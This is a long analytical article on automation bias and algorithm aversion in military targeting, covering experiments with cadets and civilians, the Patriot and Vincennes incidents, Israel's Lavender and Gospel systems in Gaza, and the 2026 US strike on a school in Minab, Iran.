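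In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, where one of the three researchers works. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course, offered a tiny course bonus, and got 236 complete answers. They compared these with the answers of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers measured automation bias using only rounds with AI advice, and only the easier ones, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture.

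| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

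The paper measures how often people followed wrong advice in two ways. Across all rounds, cadets followed it 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. In only the rounds with wrong advice, about half the total, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, based on a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

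Even the higher rates understate how often wrong advice led people to give up a correct answer, because they include cases where the person's first answer was already wrong. If people did about as well in these rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up a correct answer about 11 percent of the time when the AI contradicted it (8.3 divided by 0.77), and the civilians about 35 percent. These estimates are rough, but they are more useful to a commander who wants to know whether an officer will stand by a correct judgement.

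The finding that about 45 percent in both groups rejected correct advice needs more caution. According to the paper, this analysis covered only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 percent of them, which makes about 519 rounds, close to the 516 in the paper's count. The count therefore seems to include every round with AI advice, even when the adviser and the cadet agreed.

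If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Since most cadets were good at the task, such cases probably make up much of the 45 percent. The paper concludes that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups, and that the cadets' training didn't reduce it, but these figures can't establish either conclusion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

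Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent), and whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. The civilians showed no significant response to either description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, but the advice was right equally often however the adviser was described, so the cadets were responding to a claim about accuracy. In a real headquarters, that claim may come from the company selling the software.

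The study has other limits. Its participants were cadets, and sergeants or colonels might behave differently. Each decision took seconds, while a staff officer may work with a recommendation for hours. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

The three-year gap between the surveys is also a problem, since ChatGPT appeared in that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that most people still know little about AI. But the cadets differed from the civilians in nationality, selection, training and survey year, so the comparison can't show that military education caused the difference. Giving the survey to American university students and American cadets in the same month would remove at least the differences in year and nationality.

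### Overtrust in simulated decisions to kill

People relied on a machine much more when they couldn't check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence in their answer.

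Before the task, the researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. After a participant gave an initial answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Its script presented it as fallible. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, at a university | 423, online |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
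| Changed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people who heard the robot disagree ended up less accurate than chance. They rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, though they had seen no evidence that it was good at the task. A talking humanoid robot changed slightly more answers (67.9 percent) than a machine that showed its answer in a text box (65.1 percent), so a human-like appearance explains little of the effect.

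People held to their first answer more often when they were sure of it. In the first experiment, those who resisted the robot had started with an average confidence of 66 percent, compared with 49 percent for those who gave way. Accepting a second opinion when you are unsure is usually sensible, and the participants couldn't know that this one was worthless.

These rates are much higher than the estimates for the aircraft task, probably because people in that task could check the machine's answer against the aircraft and the guide to its features. In Holbrook's task, the evidence was no longer visible. An officer approving a strike can be in a similar position if the screen shows a label and a score but not the original picture. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't resemble how armed forces identify targets, and none of their samples consisted of soldiers, so their percentages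 don't predict how often a trained crew would defer to the machine.

### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran an experiment with senior officers studying there and at the Naval War College (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer rated nine versions of the scenario, which varied features such as the system's precision, its purpose, the casualties and the rules governing it.

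On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more when people kept some control, when international rules applied, and when it collected intelligence rather than carried out strikes. They were considering AI's reliability and consequences, which counts against the idea that officers automatically defer to machines.

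All of those averages are above the middle of the scale. They seem more favourable than an earlier summary in *Trust but verify*, where Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members question the merits of working with AI in such a war. But the officers were rating an imaginary system. None had to decide whether to follow a wrong recommendation, and the students in Skitka's experiment show how far opinions and behaviour can differ.

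People may also accept facts from a machine more readily than moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Many who were advised by the robot doubted that a computer could judge right and wrong. One called the robot "useful for intel" but didn't particularly trust its advice. None mentioned following its advice blindly, although people are unlikely to describe their own decisions that way.

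A language model mixes facts and advice in the same answer. An officer who would never let software decide whether a strike is justified may still accept its summary of who is in the building, and that summary may settle the moral question. Checking the summary means reading the original reports, which takes much longer than comparing an aircraft's tail with a guide. In both the Wharton research and the Army War College wargames, people relied too much on language models, but neither gives an error rate for soldiers comparable to the 8.3 percent for cadets.

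### Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two separate accidents, killing three people. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado that Patriot's algorithms mistook for a missile. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to failures in automatic tracking and in "identification friend or foe", the radio system meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in the automated aid started the chain of events, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings helped it continue.

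The USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer, but the official investigation does not support that description. In an endorsement printed with the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system's sensor data were accurate. He added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people had to make that identification.

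The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The flight lasted seven minutes, and Captain Rogers had less than five to decide whether to fire. An operator had pointed the identification equipment at the airfield, and it stayed pointed there as the airliner flew away. The equipment picked up a code, possibly from another aircraft, that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator reported an F-14.

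Then a member of the watch team reported that the aircraft was descending. It was above 13,000 feet when the captain gave the order to fire and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, it was climbing. Crowe called the altitude report "by far the most puzzling mistake". Three other members of the team believed the aircraft was descending, though the investigators couldn't establish that they had concluded this independently. The crew also thought it was flying at fighter speed. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

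The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airfield. Like the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared, the crew may have seen what they were expecting. "Algorithm aversion" describes the case poorly, because they didn't knowingly reject a correct identification. The mistaken F-14 report was closer to an error of commission, because the operator believed what the equipment showed without noticing that it might belong to another aircraft.

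The misreading also travelled up the chain of command. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet outside its normal corridor, but investigators found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

Crews need to know which outputs a system measures well, such as altitude, and which depend on a guess or a setting that somebody may have forgotten to change. Telling them simply to trust automation more, or to trust it less, would not be safe as a general rule. In the Patriot accidents, crews needed to recognise a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew got an altitude wrong that their screens showed correctly.

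### The operator or the organisation

If another competent operator in the same seat would probably have made the same mistake, the cause is more likely to lie in the rules, the training, the equipment or the time available. Otherwise, the problem may be one person's bias or skill. Outdated target records, which appear to have led to the strike on the school in Minab, could mislead even an operator who trusted the software exactly as much as it deserved.

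This test strongly suggests that the organisation was at fault in the Patriot accidents. If established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings, a new crew would probably have done the same. Calling this automation bias would blame the operators for following the habits of their service.

On the Vincennes, misreporting the altitude was a human error that another crew might have avoided, but the organisation had made such an error more dangerous. After the attack on the USS Stark, the Navy had told commanders that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. Crowe's recommendations also imply weaknesses in the ship's equipment and procedures. He wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and a senior officer to confirm important reports, especially ones that changed the situation just before firing.

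Crowe went further and argued that the errors probably didn't decide the outcome. Without the F-14 report, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Captain Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, the rules for an unidentified aircraft mattered more than anything the crew misread. But Crowe was defending the crew, and he also wrote that the report of a descent might have confirmed a decision Rogers was already forming. Nobody can know whether Rogers would have waited if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing. Crowe found no culpable conduct. He and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, placed heavy responsibility on Iran, and the Navy disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

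Kahn and colleagues recognise that standard procedures can require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. An experiment could give similar air-defence crews the same software with the same planted mistakes, but different rules. Under one rule, the system would fire unless somebody objected within 15 seconds. Under the other, it would fire only after somebody had stated the aircraft's altitude and approved. If crews under the first rule shot down many more friendly aircraft, the rule would explain the difference, since the crews and software would be alike. Large differences between crews under the same rule would show how much depends on the operators.

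## What do accounts of Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza show?

Most of what the public knows about AI targeting in Gaza comes from anonymous soldiers and from a military that keeps its records secret, so it is hard to tell whether a mistake was the operator's or the organisation's. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, according to Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026).

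The dispute centres on two decision-support systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites, such as tunnels and rocket launchers, as targets. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

### Gospel

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, described how Gospel works. Soldiers use it to search "the pool", a store of intercepted calls, satellite pictures, social media posts and other intelligence. Gospel combines the predictions that hundreds of algorithms make from this material. One algorithm looked in satellite pictures for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said it did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target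 bank", the military's list of targets ready to attack.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. Sustained for a year, that pace would yield 730 times as many targets, but Kochavi was comparing an ordinary year with one day of the 11-day war of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that his figures count targets produced, not strikes. The military used data science to hit 450 targets in that war, an average of about 41 a day.

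The 2023 campaign was much larger. By 10 November the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day. A week earlier it had announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, but it did not say how many of those its analysts would have found without it.

### Lavender, from a score to a strike

Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six anonymous intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

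They said Lavender learns the typical behaviour of known militants and gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they match it. The Post's sources separately described a similar score. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise it, and so could changing phones or addresses often, which many people do when fleeing a war.

In the officers' account, a name became a strike in five steps.

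1. The person's score passed a threshold that people had set. At its peak, the list held 37,000 names.
2. An officer checked that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. One senior officer, "B.", said this took 20 seconds.
3. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the man entered his family's home.
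4. Officers compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a fixed limit.
5. The air force bombed the house, usually at night and, for junior targets, with unguided bombs.

B. described his own contribution as "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

### The military's reply

The military rejected this account. In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It has also said that Gospel reduces civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

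| | Abraham's six officers | The Post's sources | The military |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores almost everyone in Gaza | Scores how likely a person is to be a militant | Organises existing intelligence |
| Time to check a target | About 20 seconds for a junior militant | 3 minutes to 5 hours, for Gospel and Lavender together | No time given |
| What the check covered | Whether the target was male | Two pieces of human intelligence, later one, sometimes only the target's sex | An independent examination by an analyst |
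| Civilian deaths allowed for one junior militant | Up to 15 or 20 | About 15 | No fixed number |
| Lavender's error rate | About 10% | None given | None given |

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, and most of its reporting on wartime checks also relies on anonymous sources. Its figure of 15 civilians comes from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group that collects soldiers' testimony. The Post's range of checking times does not necessarily contradict the 20-second figure, because the range covers both systems and the rules changed during the war.

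The military's statement mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both can be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible. But they conflict directly on whether the limit on civilian deaths was a fixed number.

They also conflict on what Lavender is. The statement says the military uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He didn't name Lavender, but the lecture is stronger evidence that the military had built such a tool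 than an anonymous interview would be.

### What later inquiries added

An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found from internal company data that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been before the attack. The figure doesn't show how much of that use was for targeting. An intelligence officer also told the AP that a system had treated a list of some 1,000 students taking school exams as a list of possible militants. The officer caught the mistake, so at least some checks involved looking at the underlying evidence.

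In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a film whose title is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers and that the film is about orders and policies, not departures from them. The soldiers appear in darkness with altered voices. One of them said that Lavender had an error rate of 15 percent and had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members.

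The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film rarely shows how close a speaker was to the events, and that the filmmakers did not ask the military to respond. It also says that some subtitles go further than the Hebrew. For example, a soldier says that a man "and his entire family" were at home, but the subtitles have him saying that they "will die". The film's 24 witnesses don't all support the same claims, since some talk about ground troops or diplomacy. The film also doesn't independently confirm the 2024 article, because Abraham reported both and some people may have spoken to him for both.

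### What one in ten would mean

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent had links to Hamas. They said the army then approved sweeping use of the list. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, officers were choosing targets from a list that included 3,700 people by mistake.

If the sample of "several hundred" was 300, chance alone could put the true rate from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

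A lower threshold could matter more. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores because commanders were demanding more. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 names, 10 percent of them wrong, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names, 30 percent of them wrong. Of the 37,000 names, 7,100 would be wrong, or 19 percent. Nobody has published the threshold at the time of the test or said whether the army repeated the test after changing it.

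Checking the target's sex would remove few of these errors. If 1,000 names included 100 mistakes and 20 of those were women, the check would leave 80 mistakes among 980 names, or about 8 percent. B. said the most common error involved a target who had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the check could not catch that.

### Who counts as a member

Abraham describes the 10 percent in two ways. In one passage, it comes from a sample that measured whether people were *affiliated* with Hamas. In another, it is the share of targets who were not in Hamas's *military wing*. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter.

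Suppose 270 of the 300 people in the sample had links to Hamas, but 45 of those 270 were police, civil defence workers or others outside the military wing. Only 225 would then be fighters, and the error rate would be 25 percent rather than 10. With the same software and the same list of 37,000 people, that would mean 9,250 people wrongly listed instead of 3,700.

The officers suggest this was a real problem. One who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. A system trained on such examples will flag similar people. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted those names as correct.

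Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools, including Lavender and Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, although the organization did not have full access to Lavender's inputs. The film's 15 percent error figure is also inconclusive, because the speaker gave no date or definition for it. Applied to 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers, it would mean 9,000 to 10,500 mistakes, but one person may have several phones.

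### Operators' bias or commanders' choice

One explanation for the quick approvals is automation bias, meaning that officers trusted the scores more than they should have. Another is that commanders knew about the errors and ordered the strikes anyway.

Some testimony fits the first explanation. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. According to the Post, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Senior commanders also received reports that did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from an analyst's, so they may not have known when to be sceptical.

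More of the testimony points to commanders' decisions. Officers said that the army told them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order and did not require them to look at the raw intelligence. Two of the Post's sources said that the number of pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction dropped from two to one at the start of the war. One of Abraham's sources defended the policy, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time and that the army accepted the risk of killing the wrong person. Automation bias doesn't explain the decision of an officer who knows the error rate and accepts it.

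The military could have spent longer than 20 seconds checking each name on Lavender's list. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target factory around the clock. If each had worked eight hours a day only on that list, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about 15 days. They also had to vet Gospel's recommendations, so longer checks would have required commanders to accept fewer strikes or a slower pace.

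The limit on civilian deaths probably mattered more than Lavender's accuracy. If the air force bombed 100 homes, ten of the targets were not militants, and four other civilians died in each home, the strikes would kill 410 civilians. A perfect list would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 50 of them, but the other 360 would still die. Ben Daniel similarly argues that greater accuracy can make commanders willing to approve more attacks.

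Other software also depended on limits that people had chosen. One soldier told the Post that his unit estimated how full buildings in northern Gaza were by comparing the number of phones active in a district with its usual population. At 25 percent or less, the display turned green and a commander could consider bombing. For example, a district with 10,000 usual residents and 2,400 active phones would be green at 24 percent, but if only half the people still there had a working phone, actual occupancy would be 48 percent. Even an accurate district average could miss a single building full of displaced families.

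Political leaders were also pressing for more strikes. Ben Daniel cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets in about 48 hours, asked why it hadn't struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. If the account is accurate, the demand for more strikes came before the sweeping approval to use Lavender. The account doesn't show that anyone ordered a particular score threshold.

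Lower ranks also made important choices. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Officers who approved strikes have a reason to say they were following orders or a machine, and their commanders have a reason to point to written rules. On the present evidence, commanders' choices explain more than individual bias does, because even an unbiased officer would have approved names quickly under the rules these sources describe. This conclusion depends on the sources describing the rules correctly.

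### What would settle it

| Evidence | Would point to operators | Would point to commanders | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of checking times and rejections | Large differences between officers under the same orders | Almost everyone equally fast | Officers' recollections |
| Orders on how to check a name | Orders required a full check and officers skipped it | Orders waived the check | The military's summary of its directives |
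| The accuracy test | Commanders had no reliable error rate | Commanders knew the rate and approved the list | Officers' recollections |
| Dated score thresholds and civilian limits | Mistakes and deaths rose while both stayed the same | Mistakes and deaths followed changes in them | Officers' recollections, few dates |

The last row could provide the clearest test. B. said that the limit on civilian deaths fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. If deaths per strike fell and rose with the limit while the same officers used the same software, the limit would be the likely cause. Investigators would need a record of each strike and the dates when the limit changed, and would have to allow for families leaving their homes as the war went on.

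The published death tolls can't replace those records. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that 83 percent of the people Israeli forces had killed by May 2025 were civilians. The Times of Israel cites senior officers' estimates of two to three civilians killed for each militant, or 67 to 75 percent civilians. Both figures combine air strikes with ground fighting, and neither separates targets that Lavender recommended from those that analysts found themselves. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

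## What did the 2026 war with Iran show?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders have said that AI helped them, but they have not published their inquiry into the war's best-known mistake, a missile strike on a primary school on the first day.

### How much of the campaign ran through Maven

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 by the one-month mark. That averages about 430 a day, roughly the rate Israel announced for its first 35 days in Gaza. The pace was much faster at the start, and *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that the first days of bombing hit far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign.

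Other counts differ. According to *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı*, a Turkish article in Ekonomist, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, said in a sworn court statement on 15 June that Maven, running xAI's Grok model, had let American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. The Wall Street Journal, cited by The Decoder, counted over 3,000 targets in the first days. Stanley's figure may exclude Israeli strikes, or strikes that went through other software.

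Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools sifted large amounts of data so that leaders could "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He added that people kept the final say over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express.

None of this shows how many targets AI found. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article from March carried by Oman Observer, says that Claude does not directly create targets. According to Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites in Iran came from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Software can greatly speed up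 strikes by ranking targets already on a list and matching them to weapons, without finding any new ones.

The military may not be able to say afterwards which strikes used AI. In February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's technology chief told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology chief had described.

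### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. American intelligence had classified the site as military, and nobody corrected the record when it became a school. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the problem to the official target database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both MIDB and its automated replacement, which is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that the agency had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy.

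The changes at the site were visible in satellite images. Walls separated the school from the compound, and the school had its own entrances and a playground with sports markings. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite picture from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people in front of the building and what looks like paint added since September 2024.

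Planners used pictures that were seven years old, according to the New York Times. Bloomberg's sources dated the first changes back almost a decade, so even those pictures may have shown part of the building's separation from the naval base. A reviewer who saw only one picture might have noticed nothing odd, because a walled building beside a naval base looks normal. Comparing an early picture with a recent one would have shown the change.

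At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but the old classification stayed in place.

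The compound was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that staff choose in advance. Albergotti's sources said that military lawyers examine Central Command's list and that reviewers look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. American doctrine also offers an optional step, target vetting, to test the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is still unclear whether anyone requested it for these targets.

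Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and officials told Bloomberg that staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have questioned the classification, but they had almost disappeared. The teams help to draw up no-strike lists, which include schools. They also tell commanders how many civilians are near a target and can suggest a smaller weapon. The programme's first standard framework dates from 2022, according to ProPublica. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by 90 percent. Bloomberg's sources said the Central Command team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site.

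Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders still reviewed the site. Investigators found that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Additional reviews add little protection when reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose five reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a mistake. If each looked at separate evidence, the mistake would get past all five only about 3 percent of the time. If all five read the same database entry, they would catch it little more often than one reviewer would.

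Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, citing The New York Times, reports that investigators believed officers at Central Command had generated the coordinates from outdated data. MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* reports that UN investigators concluded the missiles were aimed at the school and had not strayed from the compound next door. Survivors told the UN investigators that two strikes hit the school. According to Outlook India, children gathered around their teachers after the first missile, and the second killed many more.

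### How many people died

Nobody has published a final death toll for the Minab school strike. Outlook India reports that searchers recovered more than 1,000 human remains and body parts, which would make an exact count difficult. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News, gives Iranian state media's figure. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes a figure of 157 to the UN mission. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives Bloomberg's own count.

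| People killed | Children among them | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 156 | 120 | Local authorities, in MyJoyOnline |
| 157 | Not given | UN mission, in EconoTimes |
| More than 150 | At least 123 | Bloomberg, in The Straits Times |
| 168 | Not given | Iranian state media, in Gulf News |
| 175 | "Mostly children and staff" | The New York Times in March, in TRT World |

The 177 deaths in MyJoyOnline's headline combine the 156 at the school with 21 at a sports complex in Lamerd. The UN mission also attributes the Lamerd strike to the United States, but the US military denies carrying out any strike there that day.

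### What officials and investigators blamed

On 7 March President Trump told reporters that Iran had hit the school (The Intercept, 2026). But the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A person briefed on a preliminary assessment told CBS News that American forces were "likely" responsible, that they had not meant to hit a school, and that dated intelligence was a possible cause. On 11 March The New York Times reported that the military's inquiry had reached the same preliminary view about responsibility. Investigators were also examining whether AI models or other data programs had caused the mistake. On 12 March Human Rights Watch (2026) said that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the law of war requires.

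In an article for the news site Semafor, published on 18 March, Albergotti blamed people. Former military officials and others who knew parts of the campaign said that thousands of analysts had built the target lists, missed the changes in the satellite pictures, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information.

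This account explains well how the record came to be wrong, since the classification was years old and a person would have had to correct it. It explains the last days before the strike less well, because the sources spoke less than three weeks afterward and did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer-vision check. The claim that AI would have caught the mistake also relies on a hypothetical search. Central Command was already using Maven, and that did not prevent the strike on the school.

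In September, Bloomberg reported that, according to officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry, investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI among the causes. The officials also said some personnel had expected Maven to detect old or inconsistent information behind a target. These are anonymous accounts of an unpublished document, so outsiders can't tell how many people held that belief or how much weight the investigators gave it. Still, the accounts describe findings made after months of work, whereas only preliminary findings existed in March.

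Palantir replied that other people are responsible for the data in Maven and for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake, according to The New Indian Express. Both this and Bloomberg's finding could be true, because users can misunderstand what a program does even when it works as designed. Palantir's statement does not address what Central Command's staff had learned about Maven's limits, or who was supposed to teach them.

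According to Bloomberg, Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that could disqualify it. The change suggests that the earlier version lacked such a check, at least in that form.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran gave a different account on 17 September. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without properly verifying it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, and judged that the Americans had acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence. The US government rejects these findings.

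None of the accounts from Pentagon sources mentions a commander. Both versions could be partly true if someone reported that a commander was in the IRGC compound and planners used a database that still counted the school as part of it. But they imply different failures. A routine review of the list should have caught an old classification, while a report about one person's whereabouts needs checking in the hours before a strike. The Pentagon's report should show which of the two put the school on the first day's list.

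The classification was legally wrong no matter how high the confidence in it, according to an analysis in Just Security. The building was no longer a lawful target once it was a school and a wall separated it from the base. Whether the people who approved the strike were reckless is a separate question that depends on what they knew and could have checked.

### Choosing a target and checking it

Headlines about AI and Minab tend to merge two possible errors. In the first, software analyses a picture of the school, mislabels the school as a military building and proposes it as a target. In the second, software ranks the site using a label that people entered years ago and passes it to a reviewer, who assumes the system has checked the label.

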